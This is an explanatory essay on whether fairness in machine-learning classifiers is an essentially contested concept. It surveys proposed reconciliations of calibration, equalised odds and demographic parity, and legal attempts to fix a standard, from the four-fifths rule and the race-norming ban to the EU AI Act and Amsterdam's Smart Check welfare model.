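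Van der Burg says that fairness itself is not a concept of this kind, because nobody can reasonably deny that it refers to an ideal. It is less clear whether the concept of a fair classifier is one. An engineer may call a classifier "fair" simply because it has passed a statistical test, just as a positivist may call a rule "law" simply because it has the right source. Van der Burg's discussion of secret elections suggests how this could happen. Secrecy serves the ideal of democracy, but most countries have such precise rules for it that people seldom need to think about the ideal. Similarly, people in a company that always applies the same test could come to call classifiers "fair" without thinking about the ideal, though people outside the company could still ask whether the test was a good one.

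This possibility is not enough to make the concept second-order contested. As van der Burg points out, anyone can invent a neutral definition of any ideal, for instance by defining justice as giving everybody exactly the same. For a concept to be second-order contested, people must have reasonable grounds for denying that it is essentially contested. The factual and one-sided diagnoses supply such grounds, although their supporters rarely mention Gallie.

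Fairness would best be described as essentially contested if people who agreed about the records, the formulas and the decisions at stake still disagreed about what was fair, while admitting that their opponents' arguments had some force. They should also sometimes change sides for reasons that their former allies could respect. In the COMPAS dispute, people agreed on the figures but continued to disagree about fairness. Conversions of the kind Gallie described would be harder to document, and nobody seems to have looked for them.

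## Finding a meaning all sides could accept

Defenders of calibration, equalised odds and demographic parity agree about many cases. They can all refuse to call a tool fair just because it gives everyone their group's base rate as a score, or to defend an employer who deliberately interviews unqualified women to equalise interview rates. An account of fairness that explained these shared judgements would give all three sides a reason to accept it. The impossibility results don't rule out such an account, because they prove only that certain formulas conflict, and a formula may express the idea behind it poorly.

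To end the dispute, a proposal must keep what each side cared about, since otherwise one side has lost. The sides must also accept it because it convinces them, not just because it is convenient. Some researchers look for a principle from which all the criteria follow. Others revise the criteria to make them compatible, or accept approximate rather than exact equality.

### Equality of opportunity

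The criteria may be a single principle applied under different assumptions about what people deserve. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) starts from equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on things they are accountable for and not on circumstances such as race or family background. It compares the benefit each person actually receives, A, with the benefit they ought to receive given what they are accountable for, D. The difference, U = A − D, is what the person gains or loses from the classifier's mistakes. Opportunity is equal if people with the same D have the same chance of every value of U, whatever their group.

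Suppose the benefit is a loan, worth 1, and only people who would repay deserve it. For them, U is 0 if they get the loan and −1 if they don't, so equal chances across groups mean equal true positive rates. For people who would not repay, U is 1 if they get the loan and 0 if they don't, so equal chances mean equal false positive rates. Under these assumptions, the principle is equalised odds. If everyone deserves the loan equally, the same principle requires the bank to lend to the same share of each group, which is demographic parity.

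Predictive parity is harder to derive. Heidari and colleagues derive a version that covers negative predictions as well as positive ones, by assuming that people deserve what the classifier predicts and that the outcome itself is the benefit. Their example is an online course with a difficult oral exam. Software tells students whether they are likely to pass, based on how they have studied, and anyone who fails must wait a year to try again. The benefit is passing, not the prediction itself, and students are responsible for how they study. Fairness then requires students with the same prediction to be equally likely to pass, whatever their race.

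On this account, equalised odds and predictive parity conflict because they rest on incompatible moral assumptions. Heidari and colleagues think that usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so nobody needs to demand both criteria there.

The framework keeps the central concern of equalised odds, but defenders of calibration would hardly recognise their view in it. Applied to COMPAS, the derivation assumes that avoiding rearrest is the benefit and that defendants are accountable for their predicted risk. Hedden wants a score to be equally good evidence for every group, and his argument relies on neither assumption.

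The derivation also relies on two versions of equality of opportunity, so people who disagree about which version is right still disagree about fairness. The loan examples follow the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that people with the same talent and willingness to use it should have the same prospects. The exam example uses a "luck egalitarian" version, which ranks people within their own group. Suppose two women have five and three years of education, and two men have seven and five. The woman and the man with five years should have the same prospects under the Rawlsian version, whereas the luck egalitarian version matches the better-educated woman with the better-educated man.

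Heidari and colleagues leave it to stakeholders and experts to decide what people are accountable for, and they expect consensus on the most suitable criterion to be rare. In 2025 Truong and colleagues, who include Heidari, extended a later version of the framework to systems that generate text and images. They also say that it does not resolve disagreements about which factors can justify unequal treatment. The framework shifts the dispute from which formula to use to what people deserve, which at least gives the parties a clearer question to argue about.

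### A just distribution of benefits

*Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) proposes a broader principle that defines group fairness as the just distribution of utility among groups, where utility means how much decisions benefit or harm people. Applying this definition requires choosing how to measure utility, which groups to compare, which people have equal claims to utility, and what pattern of distribution counts as just.

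Baumann and colleagues prove that the standard criteria all use equality as the pattern. Demographic parity also assumes that everyone has an equal claim and that a positive decision is worth the same to each person. Equalised odds also assumes that people with the same outcome have equal claims. Predictive parity assumes that people who received the same decision have equal claims. This is an odd assumption when assessing a classifier, because the classifier's own decisions then determine whose claims are equal.

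The framework also allows patterns other than equality, and an example about a cancer drug shows why that matters. A patient loses the equivalent of 0.4 of a healthy year to untreated cancer and 0.8 to the drug's side effects. A treated patient who avoids the side effects loses nothing. If p is the chance of avoiding them, treatment helps on average only when (1 − p) × 0.8 is less than 0.4, so p must exceed 50%. A hospital treats exactly the patients who meet this condition. The drug's trials did not represent minority patients well, so they have side effects more often and the hospital treats a smaller share of them. Demographic parity would require the hospital to treat minority patients whom the drug will probably harm, or to refuse majority patients whom it will probably help. A rule that maximises the expected utility of the worst-off group would require neither.

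*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) contains a later version of the framework, which still presents the criteria as applications of one general principle of distributive justice. Almost anyone could accept this principle, but only because it lets them decide what "just" means. Someone who prefers equality and someone who prefers to help the worst-off group can both accept it and still disagree about the hospital.

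*Public justification and normatively meaningful bias* (2025), published in *Bioethics*, objects to the egalitarian assumptions themselves. It argues that when activists and policymakers call an algorithm biased, they are also demanding that its owners correct it, compensate its victims or limit its use. Such demands need a public justification, roughly one that reasonable people with different moral outlooks could accept. According to the article, the dominant accounts of bias fail this requirement because they assume some form of egalitarianism and treat any action that contributes to an unjust situation as itself wrong. Since reasonable people reject both assumptions, the article develops a conception of bias intended to be publicly justifiable.

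This is the most direct attempt to find a shared meaning, because it makes acceptability a condition of a good definition. It would also be difficult for some egalitarians to adopt. Some supporters of demographic parity think that an employer does wrong by passing on the effects of past discrimination, and they would have to stop relying on that belief when they make public demands, even if it is true. They might reasonably reject the requirement of public justification instead. Even if everyone could accept a conception, some people might still not accept it.

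### Three ways that data can mislead

Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, suggest that the right criterion depends on how the data came about. Their underlying principle is counterfactual fairness, which requires that a classifier would have made the same prediction about a person if that person had belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe this directly. But under certain assumptions, Anthis and Veitch prove that it is equivalent to a different familiar criterion in each of three situations:

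- Race affects whether the authorities report and prosecute a crime, but not whether a person commits one. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
- A dataset includes only people who had laboratory tests, and both having the disease and being richer made people more likely to have them. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to equalised odds.
- A bank has data only on people who chose to be its customers, and that choice depended on their finances and their group. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to calibration, which Anthis and Veitch define for yes-or-no predictions.

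In the first situation, a counterfactually fair classifier uses only information that race does not affect. That information is distributed the same way in both groups, so the classifier flags an equal share of each. In the second, the way people entered the dataset has linked group to outcome. Predictions can differ between groups only because outcomes do, so the difference disappears among people with the same outcome. In the third, group and outcome are linked only through the information behind the prediction, so once the prediction is known, knowing someone's group does not help to predict their outcome.

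Anthis and Veitch tested this on census data about income, to which they added an artificial group and each kind of bias in turn. With measurement error, the fair classifier's selection rates differed between groups by only 0.05 percentage points, but its calibration measure differed by 82 points. On the biased data, it was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% for an ordinary classifier. On the unbiased data, it was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 80.3%. A fairness rule that seems to reduce accuracy may therefore increase it when accuracy is measured against the truth instead of faulty records.

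This proposal is a strong candidate for a shared meaning, because it specifies when each side is right and turns much of the dispute into a question of fact. But the theorem assumes that the association between group and outcome is "purely spurious", so that changing someone's group would not change the outcome. This excludes cases where past discrimination really has kept women from gaining experience, which are among the main reasons people give for demographic parity. Real data may also contain several biases at once, in which case none of the three criteria is guaranteed to be equivalent to counterfactual fairness.

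The principle itself is also open to dispute. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant judged high-risk, and ask what it would mean for him to be white. His parents or grandparents might have been white, and he might or might not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. Anthis and Veitch leave the question open. COMPAS does not use race, so it automatically passes Long's comparison between a Black defendant and an otherwise identical white one. It could fail Anthis and Veitch's comparison, in which everything that race affects may also change, including the arrest record. People who disagree about which comparison matters will disagree about the common principle.

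### Comparing matched groups

Another approach is to revise the criteria so that they no longer conflict. In *Causal models and algorithmic fairness*, Beigang (2023) argues that a statistical method called matching can do this for equalised odds and predictive parity. A researcher builds a dataset in which the two groups have similar characteristics, then compares the classifier's performance on each group in that dataset.

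Suppose a tool flags everyone who has been arrested before. In both groups, 60% of people with an earlier arrest and 20% of people without one are arrested again. Group A has 50 people with an earlier arrest and 50 without, while group B has 25 with and 75 without. A researcher can match them by taking 25 people with an earlier arrest and 50 without from each group:

| | Group A | Group B | Either group after matching |
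|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 30% | 33% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| FPR | 33% | 14% | 20% |
| TPR | 75% | 50% | 60% |

In this example, matching makes the base rates equal, so the impossibility results no longer apply and the tool satisfies both criteria. In practice, a match may be less complete. Honenberger, Ola and colleagues, in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, describe Beigang as claiming that matching reduces the trade-off.

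Matching helps separate what a tool does from differences that existed before it. It would not automatically clear COMPAS, since part of the racial gap remained after Chouldechova's adjustments. But supporters of equalised odds could reasonably feel they had lost, because the tool in the example still flags harmless people in group A more than twice as often as harmless people in group B. If group A has more earlier arrests because police watch it more closely, matching on arrests removes the difference those supporters were complaining about. Anyone choosing which characteristics to match on must first decide which differences between groups may legitimately affect the result.

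### Base rate tracking

In 2022 the philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed a criterion called base rate tracking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it requires differences between the groups' average scores to mirror differences between their base rates. Eva argues that it is unfair to treat two groups as equally risky if one is in fact riskier. Scores that are calibrated in the strict sense always satisfy base rate tracking, because their average in each group is the base rate. But scores can satisfy base rate tracking without being calibrated. For example, shuffling calibrated scores at random within each group would leave the averages unchanged but make the scores useless for assessing individuals.

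Although base rate tracking is weaker than calibration, it still conflicts with equal error rates in the form that Kleinberg and colleagues use for scores. If x and y are again the average scores of people without and with the outcome, and both are the same across groups, a group with base rate p has an average score of

x + p × (y − x).

The groups' averages then differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (y − x). Base rate tracking requires them to differ by the whole gap, so y − x must be 1, which again requires perfect prediction (y = 1 and x = 0). Base rate tracking also rules out equal average scores whenever base rates differ. It keeps part of what calibration's defenders wanted but offers nothing to supporters of the other two criteria, so it becomes another contested criterion. The intuition behind it isn't universal, as the encyclopedia's example of airport screening shows.

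### Calibrated scores and equal errors

Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, apply calibration to the scores and equalised odds to the decisions. The equalised-odds tool from the example of two groups of a hundred people shows how this works. Among the people it flags, the outcome occurs for 80% in group A and 68% in group B. Among those it doesn't flag, the figures are 20% and 12%. If the tool's designer scores each person with the percentage for their group and flag status, the scores are calibrated. A judge who flags everyone scoring above 50% will then make the same decisions as the original tool, so the error rates will still be equal across the groups.

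Reich and Vijaykumar prove that this works whenever, in every group, the share of flagged people who have the outcome is at least as high as the threshold and the share of unflagged people who have it is below the threshold. They also give a method for finding the most accurate scores that meet the requirements. When they applied it to the Broward County data, it removed the racial gap in COMPAS's error rates and kept the scores calibrated.

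They then tested a less demanding version on an American household survey, using more than 1,800 facts about each person to predict who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. An imagined lender approves only people with a score above about 90%. The aim was to give reliable borrowers the same chance of a loan whatever their education:

| | Lender's loss | Reliable borrowers approved, more educated | Reliable borrowers approved, less educated |
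|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate scores | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% |
| Reich and Vijaykumar's scores | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Scores that omit sensitive facts | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% |

Equalising approval rates while keeping the scores calibrated cost the lender no more than equalising approval rates alone. The method was better for the lender and for reliable borrowers in both groups than the common practice of omitting sensitive facts. Compared with using the most accurate scores, it helped less educated borrowers but left the lender and reliable borrowers with more education worse off.

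This comes closest of the formal proposals to giving both sides of the COMPAS dispute what they asked for. It still doesn't give Northpointe predictive parity, as Reich and Vijaykumar acknowledge. It also requires some randomisation, so two people with the same original score may receive different final scores. Scores can also be calibrated yet leave out useful information. The best the method can do to equalise error rates between Hedden's two rooms is scramble the predictions in room A until they are as unreliable as those in room B. Everyone in either room would then have a score of 60% or 40%. The scores would be calibrated and the error rates equal, but mistakes in room A would double from four to eight, on average, and nobody in room B would benefit. Hedden could fairly object that the scores meet the formal definition of calibration but no longer reflect the best available evidence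 about each person.

### Near-equality

Few people would call a tool unfair because its false positive rates for two groups were 20.1% and 20.2%. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners are usually content with approximate equality, which makes the impossibility results much less important in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate theorem had left open how far a realistic margin would let a tool satisfy the competing fairness criteria together.

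For false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy, Bell and colleagues derive a simple formula. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by ε, the share of all possible combinations of error rates that remain available is

4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε².

With a margin of 5 percentage points and a 20-point gap in base rates, this comes to 75%. Predictive values have no formula this simple, so the researchers used a computer to count the possibilities. They conclude that a 5-point margin is enough to make false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values nearly equal when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and in some cases up to 20.

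They also looked for examples in five real datasets, covering Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese pupils, Taiwanese borrowers, Bangladeshi patients at risk of diabetes, and an American census survey. For 29 of 32 combinations of an outcome and a way of grouping people, they found a set of people whose selection would satisfy all three conditions. The size of the gap in base rates between groups did not fully determine the result. They found no solution for a Ukrainian-language exam in which the base rates were 4% for women and 11% for men, but they found many for journey times in the American survey, where the gap between racial groups was almost 21 points. Solutions were easier to find when base rates were close to 50%.

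The search used the actual outcomes, which a real classifier has to predict, so it shows only that suitable selections exist. Bell and colleagues leave open the problem of identifying them in advance. They also did not include demographic parity among their conditions.

The base rates in the COMPAS data give an idea of what near-equality could mean. The right-hand columns describe a hypothetical tool that is consistent with Chouldechova's identity:

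| | COMPAS, Black defendants | COMPAS, white defendants | Hypothetical tool, Black defendants | Hypothetical tool, white defendants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63% | 59% | 66% | 61% |
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 27% | 22% |
| TPR | 72% | 52% | 50% | 55% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% | 39% | 35% |

Every gap is now 5 points or less, and the tool comes close to demographic parity. But it would have to be slightly more accurate for white defendants than COMPAS was, and it would miss half of the Black defendants who are arrested again, compared with 28% under COMPAS. A court that worried mainly about missed cases might not accept this.

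Near-equality is a good reason not to treat the theorems as proof that every compromise must be bad. In *Maximal Combinations of Fairness Definitions*, Defrance and De Bie also identify the largest sets of common criteria that a classifier can satisfy together. But near-equality is less promising as a route to a shared meaning. Each side could accept the hypothetical tool because it nearly satisfies their own criterion, while still thinking that the other side's criterion has nothing to do with fairness. They would also have to agree on how large a difference to allow. If a court assessed 10,000 harmless people from each group, a 5-point difference in false positive rates would mean 500 more wrong flags in one group than in the other.

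### What people already think is fair

Researchers can also look for a shared meaning by asking the public. In 2019 Megha Srivastava, Hoda Heidari and Andreas Krause ran experiments in which people compared algorithms for predicting crime or skin cancer. Demographic parity matched their choices best, even after the researchers explained the alternatives. That year, Nripsuta Saxena and colleagues asked people in two online experiments how to divide loan money between applicants. Participants tended to prefer dividing it in proportion to the applicants' repayment rates. The researchers called this "calibrated fairness", although it is a way of dividing money, not calibration in the statistical sense.

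Galen Harrison and colleagues (2020) asked 502 online workers to compare two imperfect tools for bail decisions. One tool equalised one property between racial groups but not another, and the other tool did the reverse. People preferred equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but not overwhelmingly. On every trade-off tested, a substantial number of people strongly preferred each side.

These experiments don't strictly contradict one another, because they used different tasks and offered different options. But they provide no evidence that people already share a single meaning of fairness. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies with more than 25,000 observations and found that researchers used very different concepts and measures of fairness. Some studies measured views of the results of decisions, while others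 measured views of the process or the explanation. At least 23 of the studies took place in the United States, so they provide little evidence about what people elsewhere think.

The criterion people prefer in an experiment may also depend partly on how researchers describe the options. Truong and colleagues cite research in which members of the public interpreted the same fairness measure differently when given different explanations. Even a large and stable majority would not prove the minority wrong, since Hedden's argument, for example, does not depend on how many people find equalised odds attractive.

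## Getting everyone to conform to one criterion

People can follow the same rule without agreeing on what fairness is. Drivers in Britain all keep to the left, although nobody thinks the left is inherently better. If everyone who builds, buys or judges classifiers adopted one criterion as a convention of this kind, they could check whether a tool met it instead of arguing about whether the tool was fair.

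Conformity can arise in at least three ways. The disputants may choose a criterion together, as in Gallie's version. An authority, such as a legislature or a regulator, may impose one on people who still object to it. Or a default may spread without anyone choosing it, as when software vendors calculate one measure of bias, auditors report it, and employers come to treat it as the definition of fairness. Most real rules about classifiers come more from authority and habit than from agreement.

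### Why people might accept a rule they think is wrong

A bank can't wait for philosophers to agree on a criterion of fairness before it decides on loan applications. If base rates differ between groups, any useful but imperfect model will violate at least one of the three criteria, so if the bank doesn't choose between them, whoever builds the model will. A public rule at least makes the choice visible and gives applicants a definite standard to hold the bank to.

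People also need to know the rule in advance. If each judge applied their own idea of fairness, an employer buying a hiring tool could not tell whether it was lawful, and two applicants with the same complaint might get opposite verdicts. Someone who thinks the rule is mistaken may therefore still prefer it to a better one whose application nobody can predict.

This argument shows that there should be a rule, but not which one. Choosing a criterion also differs from choosing a side of the road, because drivers gain from keeping to the same side and it makes almost no difference to them which side it is. With classifiers, some people miss out on jobs or loans they would have got under a different criterion, so they have a lasting reason to try to change the rule.

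### The four-fifths rule

American employment law has had a numerical test for unequal selection since 1978. Its background is the Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, recounts the case from a critic's point of view. The company required applicants to have finished high school or to pass an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately kept out Black applicants. The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 even if the company had not meant to discriminate, which made disparate impact a ground for lawsuits.

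Federal agencies at first had separate guidelines on how employers should check their tests. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Civil Service Commission jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The agencies chose to conform with one another, but they imposed the result on employers.

The Guidelines contain the four-fifths rule, which is still in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024). Under this rule, the agencies generally treat a difference in selection rates as evidence of adverse impact if one group's rate is less than 80% of the rate for the race, sex or ethnic group with the highest rate. If an employer hires 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, the ratio is 70%, and the employer would be expected to explain the difference.

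Like demographic parity, the rule compares selection rates and ignores how anyone later performs. It can be applied to the example of two groups of a hundred people. Suppose the outcome is doing badly in a job, and the employer rejects everyone the tool flags. The favourable result is then not being flagged:

| | Not flagged, group A | Not flagged, group B | Ratio | Four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
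| Calibrated tool | 50 | 75 | 0.67 | Fails |
| Equalised odds | 50 | 59 | 0.85 | Passes |
| Demographic parity | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | Passes |
| Perfect prediction | 50 | 65 | 0.77 | Fails |

The tool with equal error rates passes even though it violates demographic parity, while a tool that made no mistakes would fail. Equalising the error rates doesn't help anyone in group A, where every tool leaves 50 people unflagged. It improves the ratio only by rejecting 16 more people in group B, half of them wrongly.

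A ratio also depends on which result people count. If a tool flags 10% of one group and 5% of another, the first group is twice as likely to be flagged. But 90% of the first group and 95% of the second are not flagged, and the ratio of those rates is 0.95. This rarely causes trouble in hiring, where being selected is clearly the favourable result. It would cause a lot of trouble in fraud detection, where most people are never flagged.

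These oddities matter less because neither failing nor passing the test settles the case. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), differences too small to fail the test may still count as adverse impact. Since 1991 a disparate-impact claim has gone through three steps. First, the applicant shows that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If that defence succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

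The defence makes the outcome relevant again. Under the Guidelines, an employer can validate a test with data showing that it predicts important parts of job performance. The perfect tool would pass easily. The calibrated tool would have a good defence too, since 80% of the people it flags would do badly, compared with 20% of those it doesn't flag. A rejected member of group A might then propose the tool with equal error rates as an alternative, because it makes the same number of mistakes, 20 in each group. But in group B it makes 13 wrong rejections and 7 bad hires, while the calibrated tool makes 5 and 15. Whether the two are equally effective depends on how bad each kind of mistake is for the employer, so a judge who started with a simple ratio may end up weighing errors.

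### The ban on adjusting scores

An employer whose test fails the four-fifths rule might try to correct the scores. American public employment offices once did something like this with the General Aptitude Test Battery, by comparing each job applicant only with members of the same racial group. A Black applicant who did better than 70% of Black test-takers received the same score as a white applicant who did better than 70% of white test-takers. If employers then hired the top scorers, they would select similar shares of each group.

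In 1989 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences called this practice, known as race-norming, scientifically justified. The test predicted job performance only modestly, and the committee found that the test's errors harmed minority workers more than majority workers. This reasoning is close to the modern argument for equalised odds, although the practice moved selection towards demographic parity.

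Congress banned race-norming two years later with support from both parties. The ban forbids employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin (quoted in Wisconsin Attorney General, 1992). This rules out one of the simplest ways to equalise error rates, setting a separate threshold for each group. The employer in the example could not reach equalised odds by holding group B to a stricter cut-off and would have to find a different test.

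The ban's wording was open to dispute from the start. The Wisconsin opinion addresses whether it unambiguously outlawed the state's "expanded certification", under which officials could add candidates from under-represented groups to the list they sent to a hiring manager. It is now similarly unclear whether a developer who uses race while training a machine learning model, but not when scoring applicants, has altered the results of a test.

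The Supreme Court faced this tension directly in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven gave firefighters a promotion exam, and white firefighters did better than the others. Fearing a disparate-impact lawsuit, the city threw out the results. The Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a lawsuit. American employers therefore have more than one criterion to conform to. They must watch for unequal results, but they may not correct them by treating people differently because of race.

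### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, uses the four-fifths rule's calculation but not its threshold. Employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor calculate impact ratios, meaning each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law doesn't specify how much inequality is acceptable, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the figure might help someone suing under another law.

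Employers have often not published even that. Lucas Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents and reported in 2024 that they had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

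Use of the measure has spread beyond the law. PrevueHR's *Adverse Impact and the Four-Fifths Rule*, a test vendor's guide for hiring teams, presents the ratio as the most common way to evaluate adverse impact. Employers who rely on such guides or on a vendor's audit may never have considered calibration or error rates.

But even with a default measure, people still have to decide which applicants to compare. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports on a Stanford study of 4 million applications for 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's tool. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately and found disparities that averaging over all positions had hidden. By that standard, 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the tool disadvantaged their group.

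Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a warehouse job and another 100 from each apply for a job in finance. The tool advances 60 from the first group and 40 from the second for the warehouse job, and the reverse for finance. Overall it advances half of each group, a ratio of 1, but for each job the ratio is 0.67. Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, says it found roughly this pattern. American law treats each position separately, so an employer can pass an audit based on the overall ratio and still face a claim. The vendor and an applicant could both sincerely cite the four-fifths rule, the vendor using the overall ratio and the applicant using the ratio for one job.

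### The American reversal

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which set out to end the federal government's use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The EEOC then stopped investigating complaints that rest only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. Bloomberg Government's *Labor Department Seeks to Alter Bias Shields for Grant Programs* (2026) reports that the Labor Department sent a similar change to the White House in March 2026.

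In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel went further and concluded that the Guidelines themselves are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. It argued that almost any selection procedure has an unequal effect on some group, so employers who fear a lawsuit will start making decisions by race to keep their numbers balanced. It cited *Ricci* as an example.

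The opinion keeps the three steps but changes how hard each one is. Employers would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and tests such as the SAT would count as job-related unless someone proved otherwise. Applicants would have to prove that the practice itself caused the disparity and that an alternative would work just as well, including on cost. If the alternative's effectiveness were reasonably debatable, they would lose. In the two-group example, an employer more worried about bad hires than wrong rejections would probably prefer the tool with equal error rates, but one worried about unfilled vacancies could easily defend the calibrated tool.

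This reflects a disagreement about why unequal selection rates matter. The Office of Legal Counsel treats disparate impact as a way to detect hidden intent, so a disparity matters only as evidence that somebody probably discriminated on purpose. The Court in *Griggs* wrote that Congress had aimed the law at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at motives. On that view, an arbitrary barrier that keeps out a racial group is wrong in itself. Officials applied the four-fifths rule for decades without having to settle whether a ratio of 0.67 was evidence of intentional discrimination or part of the wrong itself.

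The opinion does not change the statute. It also leaves private lawsuits and state-law claims in place, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm's commentary, likewise warns that the opinion does not end disparate-impact claims. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. The EEOC's published timetable put final action in November 2026 and the effective date in January 2027. But according to the EEOC's summary, which the National Law Review quotes, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines. The Guidelines, which four agencies adopted in order to be uniform, may therefore soon have different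 standing in different agencies.

Employers have lost much of the predictability that justified having a rule. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* notes that some state laws may still require employers to collect data on race and sex, even though the federal government objects to the theory that makes the data useful. An employer might face a private or state claim if it drops its checks, or a claim of intentional discrimination if it acts on the results.

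Supporters of disparate impact have not given up either. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, writes that the legal test for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. She regards this test as one of the few existing protections against automated tools that reject qualified people for reasons nobody can explain. She and the Office of Legal Counsel agree that job-related tests are legitimate. They disagree about whether an employer must prove that a test is job-related once it has excluded a group, or whether everyone should presume that it is.

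### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes many of the uses that people argue about as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring, welfare benefits and law enforcement. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to prevent those biases, and put the system through a conformity assessment. Public bodies and some companies that use these systems must assess the effects on fundamental rights. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) explain in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that the rights assessment identifies the groups at risk and the arrangements for reducing harm and providing redress, but that the Act only encourages consulting those groups "where appropriate".

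The Act does not name a fairness criterion or set a maximum difference between groups. One provider could calibrate its scores and another equalise its error rates, and both could say they had dealt with bias. An amendment in force since July 2026 has postponed the duties for high-risk systems (until December 2027 for uses like hiring and welfare) while standards bodies finish the technical detail. If those bodies settle on one measure, companies across Europe may adopt it for convenience, even though no legislator voted for it.

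Ragnedda and Ruiu doubt that a better measure would be enough, because an audit usually begins after an institution has decided what to predict. They return to the American health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of needs. Using a closer measure of need would have more than doubled the Black share of selected patients, to 46.5%. A rule that required calibration but let the provider choose what to predict would not have prompted that change.

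### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam chose its own criterion, tested its model against that criterion before and after adjusting it, and then tried the model on real people. The city wanted a tool to decide which welfare applications deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the model, Smart Check, using the city's code and its results for different groups. Smart Check scored each applicant using 15 facts, none of them explicitly gender or ethnic background, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. Investigators could demand bank statements from people who were flagged, call them to meetings and visit their homes, though a flag did not mean rejection.

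The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists several formal assessments that the city carried out, including one on data protection and one on human rights. The city also sought advice from the consultancy Deloitte and the Civic AI Lab, according to *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post on The Digital Speaker. Officials also consulted the city's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients. MIT Technology Review reports that members of the council objected to the project, so the people with most at stake were not voluntary parties to the choice of criterion.

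The city chose to equalise the false positive share, Lighthouse Reports' term for the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. Officials reasoned that needless investigations are a burden that groups should bear equally. They considered equalising the share of flags that were wrong, which amounts to predictive parity, but thought this was more about efficiency than about harm to vulnerable groups.

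This measure is not the same as the false positive rate (FPR). If p is a group's base rate,

false positive share = (1 − p) × FPR.

A tool that satisfies equalised odds therefore violates the city's criterion whenever base rates differ and the tool wrongly flags anyone. In the two-group example, the tool with equal error rates wrongly flags 10% of group A and 13% of group B.

Lighthouse Reports publishes these figures for the original model:

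| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Three of the measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests the opposite, much as in the COMPAS dispute. By the formula above, about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data deserved investigation. If the city had lowered the false positive share of non-Dutch applicants to 13.7%, those who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for their Dutch counterparts, and a supporter of equalised odds would not have considered that difference fair.

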